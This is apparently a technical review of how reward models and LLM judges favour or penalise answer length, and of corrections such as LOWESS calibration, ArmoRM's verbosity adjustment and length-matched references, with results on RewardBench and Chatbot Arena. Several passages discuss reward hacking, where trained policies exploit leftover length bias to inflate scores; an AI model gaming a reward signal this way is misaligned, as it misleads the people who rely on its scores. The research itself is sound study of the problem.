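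Dubois and colleagues suggest trying their correction in RLHF, but the formula cannot score a single answer. Setting the length term to zero leaves only θ, ψ and γ_x, which describe the model and the instruction. An excellent answer and a wrong one by the same policy to the same prompt would get the same value, though a reward must distinguish them. A new prompt would also need an estimate of γ_x, which takes judgments of many models' answers to it. Huang and colleagues likewise note that this regression can't be used directly for general reward calibration because it needs model and instruction identities. A residual can score a single answer because it starts from that answer's own score and keeps the part the fit doesn't explain.

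### A coefficient from a reference dataset

A correction can also be fitted once on a fixed dataset and then built into the reward model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this in ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that predicts ratings for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network weights the objectives according to the prompt, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous and correctness for more in a math problem. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

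Most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, and a weighted average with no negative weights cannot cancel what they have in common. Before averaging, ArmoRM therefore adjusts each objective:

adjusted r_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues choose each λ_i so that the adjusted objective has zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers. Because they use rank correlation, they have to find λ_i by numerical search. With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the least-squares slope, and the adjusted objective would be the residual of a linear regression.

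With gating weights g_i, the final score is

R = Σ g_i · r_i − (Σ g_i · λ_i) · r_verbosity.

Each λ_i is the same for every prompt, but the total deduction per point of verbosity varies with the prompt's gating weights. Suppose λ is 0.2 for correctness and 0.6 for helpfulness. A prompt with weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on helpfulness has a total coefficient of 0.28. Swapping the weights raises it to 0.52. A single length trend for all prompts can't vary in this way. However, the gating network learns its weights from preference data, and nothing ensures that they suit the length effect.

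The adjustment also works on one new answer at a time, without a batch, and the reward function stays the same throughout training. A LOWESS curve fitted to a batch, however, can follow a nonlinear trend and can be refitted when the policy's answers change. ArmoRM's coefficients give zero correlation only for answers like those in UltraFeedback, and even there a nonlinear dependence can remain, as it can with a fitted straight line.

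ArmoRM subtracts a predicted verbosity rating rather than a character count, so two answers of equal length can get different deductions. This may help if the rating identifies padding, but an inaccurate rating makes the correction inaccurate, and some dependence on length can remain. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* used ArmoRM to evaluate its trained policies, but still regressed the scores on length and subtracted the fitted effect.

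ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same base model. But ArmoRM also differs in its objectives, training data and gating, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verbosity adjustment contributes.

### References of matching length

If the reference is as long as the answer, the length bonuses cancel in D and no regression is necessary. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) use this idea in AdapAlpaca, an evaluation they present in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 answer every AlpacaEval instruction once in each of five length ranges: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range.

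Hu and colleagues base the design on a theory of why longer answers win, which splits the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, the absence of toxic language and similar properties, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy and which usually grows with length. To separate the two, they had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and compared them with its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times in a row made it longer without adding information, and it won less than half the time. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers that covered more of the question won more often, and concise ones less often. When GPT-4 is the judge, length seems to help mostly because longer answers contain more information.

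Adding information raises the win rate only up to a point. Against the standard baseline, whose answers average 364 words, the shortest of the five sets of references had a win rate of 21%. The rate rose to 71% for references of 600–800 words, then fell to 67% for the longest set. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as less consistency.

Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work with language models compare the answers with both the standard baseline and the length-matched references. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions.

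| Instruction to GPT-4 (Hu and colleagues) | People, standard baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched references | GPT-4 as judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With matched references, GPT-4's verdicts were within 1.2 points of people's, both here and in the same test with two other models. The length-controlled win rate differed by as much as 24 points from people's choices against the standard baseline, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. That isn't a fair test, because the two measures should differ. People compared answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal.

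It makes more sense to compare the length-controlled win rate with people's choices when the references matched the answers in length. For GPT-4, the gap is between 2 and 10 points. It is much larger for the concise answers of the other two models. Llama 3 70B gets 25.7% after length control but won only 7.2% against references of matching length, and Qwen1.5 72B gets 31.0% against 8.6%. The two methods don't estimate quite the same thing, since the regression estimates how the short answer would do at the baseline's length, while the matched comparison is between two short answers. Even so, gaps of around 20 points suggest that the regression gives weak answers too much credit for being short, much as it did with the truncated ones. If nearly all of a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, few comparisons show how it does at equal length.

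A matched reference can still differ a lot in length from the answer, since 210 words and 390 words fall into the same range, and answers of more than 1,000 words have no reference at all. Writing references to a word limit may also change their quality. In principle, a reward could use matched references too, by subtracting the reward model's score for a reference of similar length to the same prompt. This would remove both C and most of the length bonus, but only if the references are equally good at every length. If the 700-word reference is better than the 150-word one, the subtraction removes credit that a good long answer has earned.

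### Little use in training so far

Papers from 2025 and 2026 propose many length corrections, but none appears to train a policy on the residual from a reference-based regression. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* comes closest, but it uses its regression only to evaluate trained policies. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits its curve to absolute length, without a reference answer.

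Other recent methods use a reference for one part of the job. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) applies Fu and colleagues' sigmoid to the reward for Qwen3 models and handles length separately, by rescaling rewards. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a reward for reasoning problems in which a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets

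1 − α · σ( (length − mean) / standard deviation ),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt. At α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.85. Measuring length against the prompt's own correct answers spares hard problems that need long reasoning. But someone sets α in advance, and its purpose is to save tokens, since a check for the correct final answer has no length bonus to remove.

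## When the remainder measures quality and when it does not

Most prompts have no such check, so nobody can look up the quality of a response directly. Whether the calibrated score measures quality once the length trend is removed depends on three assumptions that Huang and colleagues make about the batch.

- The expected true margin is zero at any pair of lengths. Take all pairs of answers to the same prompt in which one answer has 500 characters and the other 2,000. Sometimes the short one is better and sometimes the long one, but the average difference in quality is zero.
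- The data are dense, so the batch has answers at or near every length in its range.
- The bias varies slowly. Two answers of similar length get a similar bonus, and the difference is never more than some constant K times the difference in length.

Dense data and a slowly varying bias make it possible to estimate the trend at one length from answers of nearby lengths. Counting the answers in each range of lengths shows whether the data are dense, and a plot of the scores would probably show any sudden jump. But lengths and scores alone can't confirm the zero-margin assumption. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to every long answer in a batch where long and short answers are equally good. In a second batch, it adds nothing, but the long answers are better by half a point. Both batches have the same lengths and scores, so every estimator gives the same trend for both. Subtracting that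 trend removes a bias from the first batch and a real difference in quality from the second. Huang and colleagues assume that quality and length are independent, so they treat the whole LOWESS curve as bias.

### What the regression removes

To see what is left after the subtraction, measure each answer's quality relative to the average answer to the same prompt. Let C(q) stand for everything that all answers to prompt q have in common, including the arbitrary constant from training. The raw score is then

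r = quality + b(length) + C(q).

The trend is the average of this sum at each length:

t(length) = b(length) + m(length) + c(length).

Here m is the average relative quality of answers of that length, and c is the average of C over the prompts they belong to. At full strength, the calibrated margin between two answers to the same prompt is

[quality 1 − quality 2] − [m(length 1) − m(length 2)] − [c(length 1) − c(length 2)].

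Calibration removes the length bonus b, as intended, but the margin equals the difference in quality only if m and c are both flat or happen to cancel. If m rises with length, the calibrated score measures how far an answer exceeds the usual quality for its length. Suppose c is flat and answers of 2,000 characters are on average 0.6 points better than answers of 500 characters to the same prompt. A 2,000-character answer that is 0.4 points better than a 500-character one then scores 0.2 points lower after calibration.

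The zero-margin assumption makes m flat but doesn't constrain c, because it concerns pairs of answers to one prompt, while the trend averages scores over answers to many prompts. The method therefore also requires that prompts with long answers not have systematically higher or lower scores than prompts with short ones. The three assumptions, read literally, don't include this condition.

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem from econometrics helps explain why regression can't make these distinctions by itself. Suppose an analyst regresses scores on length and correctness together. By the theorem, the analyst would get the same coefficient for correctness by regressing score and correctness separately on length, then regressing the score residuals on the correctness residuals. This is what it means to control for length, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that subtracting a fitted length effect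 from a reward is an operation of this kind.

The theorem is a fact about least squares and holds for any data. The residual therefore has no linear relationship with length in the batch, whether the reward model rewards length itself, rewards the thoroughness that comes with it, or gives high scores to prompts that need long answers. The theorem describes removing length from both the score and quality, but calibration removes it only from the score. A person choosing between two answers cares about all of their quality, including the part that comes with length.

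The fitted trend is therefore an association. It doesn't show how the score would change if someone made an answer longer and changed nothing else. Lamparth and colleagues note that estimating this causal effect takes either interventions or independence assumptions that preference data don't justify. The effect of length is especially hard to isolate because a longer answer can be more comprehensive and can also contain more hedging. A regression on length alone treats whatever the reward model adds or deducts for either as due to length.

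### Prompts where length is part of quality

The zero-margin assumption fails when every prompt in a set asks for a concise answer, the case for which Huang and colleagues added the calibration strength γ. (They write that true reward and length would then be positively correlated, which looks like a slip for negatively.)

Adjusting γ works in simple cases, but the right value can be far from 1. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus of 0.5 points per thousand characters, while true quality falls by 0.3 points because the prompts ask for brevity. The fitted trend is then 0.2 points per thousand characters. At γ = 1, the calibrated score no longer depends on length, even though the prompts asked for short answers. Removing the full 0.5-point bonus takes γ = 2.5. If quality falls by 0.5 points instead, the two effects cancel and the trend is flat. Changing γ then has no effect, because γ only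 scales the trend and can't separate the bonus from the change in quality.

The correction also uses one γ for the whole batch. Always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench as a whole and 90% of the time on Chat Hard, its subset of difficult chat prompts. The zero-margin assumption therefore fails on the full benchmark, and fails much more badly on Chat Hard. Lamparth and colleagues make a related distinction between corrections that are merely too large, which rescaling can fix, and corrections that remove information about quality, which rescaling generally can't fix.

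The zero-margin assumption only has to hold on average. If half the prompts call for detail and half for brevity, m can be flat over the whole batch. If c is also flat, subtracting the trend removes only the bonus and preserves the true preference for long or short answers on each prompt. This suggests fitting the trend on a broad mix of prompts and then applying it to the prompts that call for brevity. In the example above, that trend would rise by 0.5 points per thousand characters, and γ = 1 would be correct. Huang and colleagues fit and apply the trend on the same batch, so they need γ to correct for an unusual set of prompts.

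Correctness labels make it possible to keep at least one part of quality, correctness, out of the length trend. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this for a critic (a model that estimates how well an answer will do) whose score is meant to serve as a reward. Long answers in the critic's training data are less often correct, so they partly deserve their lower scores. The paper estimates the length trend within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones, then subtracts it in a way that preserves the gap between the two groups.

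Even then, the correction was incomplete. The correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones, so the subtraction was apparently too weak for correct answers and too strong for incorrect ones. When the researchers trained policies on the scores, answers became 35.2% shorter with no subtraction and 33.6% longer with the full subtraction. The paper attributes both changes to policies exploiting the remaining length dependence. The approach also needs correctness labels, which open-ended prompts don't have.

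### Prompts that differ in both length and score

Calibration can also go wrong when length has nothing to do with quality, because different prompts get answers of different lengths and scores at different levels. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the average score for prompts that ask for academic papers can be far above the average for prompts that ask for briefs. Papers are also usually longer, so in a plot of score against length over both groups, the difference in average score would look like a preference for length.

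For a straight-line fit, the size of the error follows from four quantities. V_b is the variance between prompts in their average answer length, and V_w is the variance of length among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. β_b is the slope of the prompts' average scores on their average lengths, and β_w is the slope among answers to the same prompt. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two slopes:

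pooled slope = (V_b · β_b + V_w · β_w) / (V_b + V_w).

Lamparth and colleagues derive the general version, for several features at once. Subtracting the pooled line changes the slope among answers to the same prompt from β_w to

β_w − pooled slope = V_b · (β_w − β_b) / (V_b + V_w).

This is zero only if all prompts have the same average answer length or the two slopes are equal. If β_b is larger than β_w, the correction is too large and the calibrated score favors short answers. If β_b is smaller, some preference for long answers remains.

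For example, suppose half the answers in a batch reply to factual questions, and each is 200 characters long and scores 0. The other half are essays that each score 2, with one essay of 1,500 characters and one of 2,500 for each prompt. The reward model is neutral about length, since it gives both essays for a prompt the same score. In this batch, V_b is 810,000, V_w is 125,000, β_b is 0.00111 and β_w is 0. The pooled slope is 900 / 935,000, or about 0.00096 points per character. Subtracting it gives the shorter essay a 0.96-point advantage over an equally good longer one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap implies a 72% chance that a person would prefer the shorter essay, compared with the correct 50% from the raw scores.

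The result also depends on the arbitrary offset between essay scores and factual-answer scores. Subtracting 2 from every essay's score makes the pooled slope zero, so the essays get no correction. Adding 4 to every factual answer's original score instead makes the pooled slope −0.00096, which gives the longer essay the 0.96-point advantage. The original reward model and these two shifted versions have the same training loss and, under a KL penalty, the same optimal policy, but after calibration their optimal policies all differ.

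A narrow local fit avoids the error in this example. Around 1,500 and 2,500 characters the batch contains only essays, all with a score of 2, so the correction subtracts the same amount at both lengths and leaves the comparison unchanged. This works only because the factual answers and the essays don't overlap in length. Suppose instead that prompts vary continuously, from those that call for a sentence to those that call for several pages. Each prompt has a typical length L, one answer 300 characters shorter than L and one 300 characters longer. Both answers score L / 1,000, so the reward model is again neutral. Except near the ends of the range, half the answers of any given length come from prompts whose typical length is 300 characters greater, and half from prompts whose typical length is 300 characters less. The average score at each length is therefore the length divided by 1,000,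 and even a perfect local fit gives the shorter answer to every prompt an extra 0.6 points. More data would make the estimate of this trend more precise but wouldn't remove the error. All three of Huang and colleagues' assumptions hold here for answers to the same prompt.

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the slope, much as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* does with its reference answers. Lamparth and colleagues also suggest using the resulting slope as a diagnostic. If the pooled slope is large and the prompt-centered slope is small, most of the apparent length dependence comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect what a policy learns. The centered fit needs at least two answers of different lengths per prompt. Huang and colleagues had five answers per prompt in their training batches, so they could have computed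 the centered slope.

Differences between prompts may also matter most in those batches. One policy wrote all five answers to each prompt, and answers by the same policy tend to be similar in length. About 80% of the pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with less than 40% in the AlpacaEval batch, where the answers come from 184 models. The smaller V_w is relative to V_b, the closer the pooled slope is to β_b, which does not measure how the reward model scores two answers to the same prompt.

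Researchers can also vary length on purpose. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has two language models answer the same medical cases under three prompts that ask for different levels of verbosity, then fits average score against average length over the three conditions. Every condition contains the same cases, so differences between cases can't produce the slope. If the slope is negative, the benchmark sets it to zero. Otherwise, it deducts points from answers longer than a typical length and adds points to shorter ones. The design still can't show whether the verbose answers deserved their higher scores, since a longer clinical answer may contain more of the necessary reasoning.

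### A test with correctness held fixed

Math problems make it easier to keep quality fixed, because a solution can become much longer while its answer stays correct. Fein and colleagues used this in a test on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct try each problem 100 times, checked the answers, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then told the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context but the same answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

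Five reward models scored the solutions. The table shows how often each one scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. The last column shows the rank correlation between score and length, pooled over all answers in RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark with a wide range of prompts.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change (points) | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 |
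|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.267 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favors longer answers. It can't tell correct from incorrect solutions when they are about equally long, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and more often prefer a wrong solution when the correct one is verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

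Yet the pooled correlation is positive for all five models. For the four newer ones, it suggests a preference for long answers, while the controlled test shows a penalty. The test can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Prompts that call for long answers may get higher scores in general, as in the essay example. The longer answers in RewardBench 2 may also be better on average. Or the reward models may favor length in some kinds of prompts and penalize it in math, contrary to the assumption that the length bonus is the same for every prompt.

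If the pooled trend fitted to a broad batch rises with length, as these correlations suggest, subtracting it lowers the score of a 477-word solution more than that of a 184-word one. The four newer models already score the verbose correct solutions too low, so after the subtraction they would score the wrong solution higher even more often. For DeBERTa, the same subtraction would move the scores in the right direction.

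The size of the penalty is less certain than its direction. The rewrites differ from the originals in more than length. An 8-billion-parameter model told to be much more verbose will probably add padding, which a reward model may reasonably score lower. That could justify ranking the verbose solution below the concise one, but not below a wrong one. Three of the four newer models also come from the same developer and share a training pipeline, so the four are not independent cases.

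Fein and colleagues also tried a correction inside the reward model. Before the model computed the score, they removed the direction in its internal representation that separates verbose from concise correct solutions. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this raised the win rate of verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed accuracy with concise solutions. But the pooled correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.369 to 0.441, so the correction would look like a failure if judged by pooled correlation alone.

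## Whether calibrated scores agree better with human preferences

LOWESS reduces the correlation between score and length almost to zero, but this doesn't show that the scores have improved. The correlation is computed without human judgments, and random numbers would have no correlation with length either. Calibration is worthwhile only if it makes the scores rank answers more as people would. Huang and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers with a known winner, and on language models that people had ranked by voting.

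### Gains on RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four subsets (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and its overall score weights the four accuracies equally, regardless of subset size. Huang and colleagues took 33 Bradley-Terry reward models from the benchmark's August 2024 leaderboard, leaving out any that did no better than guessing. They fitted a separate LOWESS curve to each model's scores, using the same settings for all 33.

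LOWESS raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 2.93 points on average, though five models got worse, by about one point at most. When Huang and colleagues combined LOWESS with the fixed length penalty, the average gain was 3.11 points and four models got slightly worse. Strong reward models improved too, and after the combined correction nine models scored above GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge.

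Huang and colleagues also compared calibration with ensembles, which combine two reward models. Calibrating one reward model usually helped more than pairing it with another, unless the other was much stronger. This makes sense if most reward models share the length bias, because combining two models that both score long answers too high doesn't remove the bias.

The 46 reward models derived from DPO gained less, 1.60 points with LOWESS and 1.68 with LOWESS plus the penalty. The penalty alone had no effect on most of them, because their scores are too large for subtracting 0.001 per character to matter. The moving average helped most of these models but lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's accuracy to about chance.

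Each of these gains in accuracy is the share of preferences that calibration corrected minus the share it made wrong. Huang and colleagues' counts of reversals show that LOWESS changes the preferences of strongly biased reward models most, but not how many of those changes were improvements. The fixed penalty was erratic, and it reversed no pairs for some reward models that strongly favored long answers.

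### A benchmark where short answers usually win

Always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench and 90% of the time on its Chat Hard section. For a reward model that favors long answers, calibration mostly changes choices from the longer answer to the shorter one. If it reverses 10% of pairs in this direction, regardless of quality, then 6% of all pairs become right and 4% become wrong, a gain of two points. On Chat Hard, 9% become right and 1% become wrong, a gain of eight points. This alone adds two points to the overall score, because Chat Hard makes up a quarter of it. Huang and colleagues measured gains not much larger than these.

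Real reversals occur where the raw margin is small and the trend differs a lot between the two lengths, rather than at random, so the example can't show how much of the gain comes from the benchmark's tilt toward short answers. But two of Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the tilt contributes. The best average came from overcorrecting, at γ = 1.4, though the extra gain over γ = 1 is too small to be strong evidence. The gain from LOWESS was also larger for reward models with a stronger preference for long answers, with a correlation of 0.47 on the whole benchmark and 0.76 on Chat Hard.

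Huang and colleagues take these two correlations to mean that the most biased reward models benefit most. The labels' tilt toward shorter answers would produce the same pattern. Calibration shifts a reward model that favors long answers toward shorter ones, which the labels usually favor, and shifts one that favors short answers toward longer ones, which they usually don't. If removing bias were the whole explanation, reward models with a strong preference for short answers should gain about as much as those with an equally strong preference for long ones.

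The same correction would look harmful on data where the longer text is usually better instead. In the original comparisons of legal documents by Yang and colleagues, the longer document was the better one in 99.3% of cases, so switching the preference to the shorter document would almost always be a mistake.

A fairer test would report separate accuracies for pairs in which the longer answer is better and pairs in which the shorter one is. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* evaluates its reward models this way, because a length-biased model does well on the first group even if its scores don't reflect quality. Always picking the shorter answer would score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so the two accuracies would average 50%. A correction that raises this average must do more than shift the preference toward short answers. Huang and colleagues don't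 split their results this way.

They also fitted each trend, without labels, to the same answers they tested it on. Fein and colleagues later fitted the LOWESS correction to answers to 293 AlpacaEval prompts and applied it to answers to 512 others. The mean absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the trend carries over to new prompts from the same source. There is no comparable result for accuracy on held-out RewardBench pairs.

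*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on RewardBench as close to saturation. It also notes another giveaway in the benchmark's math prompts, where the preferred answer often puts the final result in a LaTeX box and the rejected one puts it after a heading. This formatting can help a reward model pick the right solution without checking the math.

### Ranking 184 language models

In their second test, which doesn't depend on RewardBench's labels, Huang and colleagues had reward models score the answers of 184 language models to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the margins over the baseline's answers into win rates, ranked the language models by win rate, and compared that ranking with the one from people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

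The paper screened the ten best Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench for length bias. Eight showed strong bias on both measures, and the main results cover only those eight. These results therefore show how calibration affects reward models with strong length bias, but provide little evidence about the other two.

Both the moving average and LOWESS brought the reward models' rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. When Huang and colleagues applied the regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval to the same reward models, it did about as well. After calibration, GRM-llama3-8B-distill reached a rank correlation of 0.975 with the Arena ranking of February 2024, close to the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues got with GPT-4 as the judge and their length correction. Another reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, reached 0.951 with a larger Arena ranking from August 2024. When Huang and colleagues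 applied LOWESS to GPT-4's pairwise verdicts, the resulting ranking agreed with the Arena about as well as the length-controlled one did.

The fixed penalty helped in most cases but made internlm2-7b-reward's ranking worse and had no effect on Eurus-RM-7b's. This is partly because answers by 184 different models differ more in length than the two answers in a typical RewardBench pair. A penalty that is about right for a gap of 300 characters can outweigh everything else in the score when the gap is 2,000.

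These results are better evidence than the RewardBench gains, because Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers. If the raw scores had favored length only as much as the voters do, removing the length trend would have reduced their agreement with the voters.

These results, however, are about ranking language models, which is easier than ranking individual answers. Averaging over 805 instructions cancels most of the errors on individual answers, and the models range from very weak to very strong, so even a flawed judge gets most of the order right. A correlation of 0.975 between two rankings of models doesn't mean that the reward model picks the answer a person would pick anywhere near 97.5% of the time.

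### Agreement with length-adjusted votes

Huang and colleagues also compared the calibrated rankings with a version of the August ranking that Chatbot Arena had adjusted for answer length. The calibrated rankings usually agreed better with this version than with the unadjusted one, and the researchers take this as further support for the method. Agreement with the raw votes is a harder test, because the adjustment and calibration both remove whatever is associated with length, deserved or not, which tends to make the two rankings more alike. Suppose voters like thorough answers, and thorough answers are long. The adjustment then removes part of the credit for thoroughness from the votes, and calibration removes part of it from the reward model's scores. Agreement rises even though both rankings now underrate thorough models. The raw votes still include that credit, so a correction that removed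 too much could lower the agreement with them.

Agreement with the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking, where FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 also reached 0.975, has the same weakness. That ranking also reflects GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

Better agreement with raw votes doesn't prove that the full correction is right. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 points per thousand characters, and voters add the equivalent of 0.2. Raw scores then overstate the value of length by 0.4, while fully calibrated scores understate it by only 0.2. Calibration improves agreement, but removing two-thirds of the length effect (γ = 2/3) would match the voters' preference for length exactly. Huang and colleagues varied γ on RewardBench and in training, but not in the ranking experiment.

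### Asking a model to be brief or detailed

The eight reward models also judged five language models that each answered AlpacaEval once normally, once as concisely as possible and once in as much detail as possible. The table shows the spread of the three win rates relative to their average. Huang and colleagues call this gameability, and a lower value means that the instruction affects the win rate less.

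| Reward model (Huang and colleagues) | Moving average | Length-controlled regression | Fixed penalty | LOWESS | LOWESS and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 8.8% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 9.4% | 10.6% | 13.6% | 9.0% | 25.6% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b | 10.5% | 13.8% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 10.8% | 12.7% | 20.2% | 10.1% | 19.0% |
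| RM-Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 14.2% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 9.9% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 9.7% | 13.7% | 23.4% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 12.2% | 18.3% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

LOWESS and the moving average both reduce the spread to about 10%, and for every reward model the spread is lower than with the length-controlled regression. LOWESS should remove a penalty applied before it, so the last two columns should be identical. They match only for Eurus-RM-7b, whose scores are so large that the penalty barely changes them. For the other seven models, the penalty seems to have stayed in the scores and biased them toward short answers. Combining the penalty with LOWESS is therefore a poor default, even though it gave the best RewardBench average.

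A low spread is a sign that a judge's scores are stable, but not that they agree with people's preferences. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have a spread of zero. People's choices vary a great deal with the instruction. In the study by Hu, Song and colleagues, people chose GPT-4's detailed answers over the standard baseline far more often than its concise ones, so a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would look highly gameable by this measure.

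### How much length the voters want

Whether calibration should bring that spread down depends on whether the target is what people choose or what they would choose if length played no part. The operators of Chatbot Arena have estimated the difference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression that explains each vote by the two models' strengths and by differences in style:

P(A preferred) = σ( s_A − s_B + w · z ).

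Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of models A and B. The vector z lists the differences between their two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages, and w holds one coefficient for each difference. The regression divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 200 tokens against 100 counts as much as 2,000 against 1,000. Setting w · z to zero ranks the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

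Arena, as the site is now called, found that length was the dominant style factor and that Markdown formatting had secondary effects. The length coefficient was 0.249, which means that if two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation of the relative length difference, the longer answer wins about 56% of the votes. The style-controlled ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025.

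The results are less clear in a newer set of votes, from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, and people voted on pairs of answers. The agents then received these votes and trained their models further before a second round of voting. The table compares the coefficients.

| Difference between the answers | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
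|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, yet the length coefficient is small and its 95% interval (−0.036 to 0.370) includes zero. This is probably because longer answers also contained more lists and bold text and more often came from the better models, and the regression attributes much of their advantage to those differences. In the second round, the coefficient is clearly positive. Estimates of how much voters like length evidently depend on which models are compared and which other features the regression includes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes in a French government-backed arena, likewise finds that the associations of formatting, length and language with votes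 overlap heavily. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of votes in that study.

The preference for length also depends on the type of request. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on models that can search the web and estimated a length coefficient for each type of request. The coefficient was significant for every type but smallest for factual lookups, where people want one fact. A single trend for all prompts can't match this variation, whatever the value of γ.

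None of these regressions shows whether voters are wrong to like longer answers. *What Wins a Vote?* makes this criticism of the Chatbot Arena study, which could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Arena's researchers acknowledge the same limit in *sentiment control*, a follow-up on the tone of answers, because their analysis is observational and a positive tone may go along with better answers.

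In *RSI Arena*, the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the votes to retrain its model, whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. After adjustment for style, the model's deficit against NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model shrank from 207 rating points to 35. The adjustment should have removed the credit for length, so either the longer answers were better in substance, which is plausible given that they started at 61 tokens, or the regression corrects too little for so large a change.

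Experiments that deliberately change length give firmer evidence. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study picked the better version, which was almost always the longer one, 66.9% of the time, so they were not simply choosing the longer document. A wider gap in length also didn't make them significantly more likely to pick the better version (p = 0.206). But rewriting the weaker version to make it longer did change their choices, so length, or the analysis that came with it, influenced them.

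### Newer benchmarks

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, comes close to the test that RewardBench can't provide. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting. A reward model compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in the Hard pairs. A reward model that scores answers on content does well on both, while one that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard. Because the style difference is reversed between the two groups, a general preference for short answers gains on Hard what it loses on Easy, so it can't raise the average by itself.

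*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with 2 billion parameters got 76.4% of the Easy pairs right but only 33.6% of the Hard ones. That is much worse than guessing and leaves a lot of room for improvement. On the Hard pairs, the correlation between its scores and length was 0.488.

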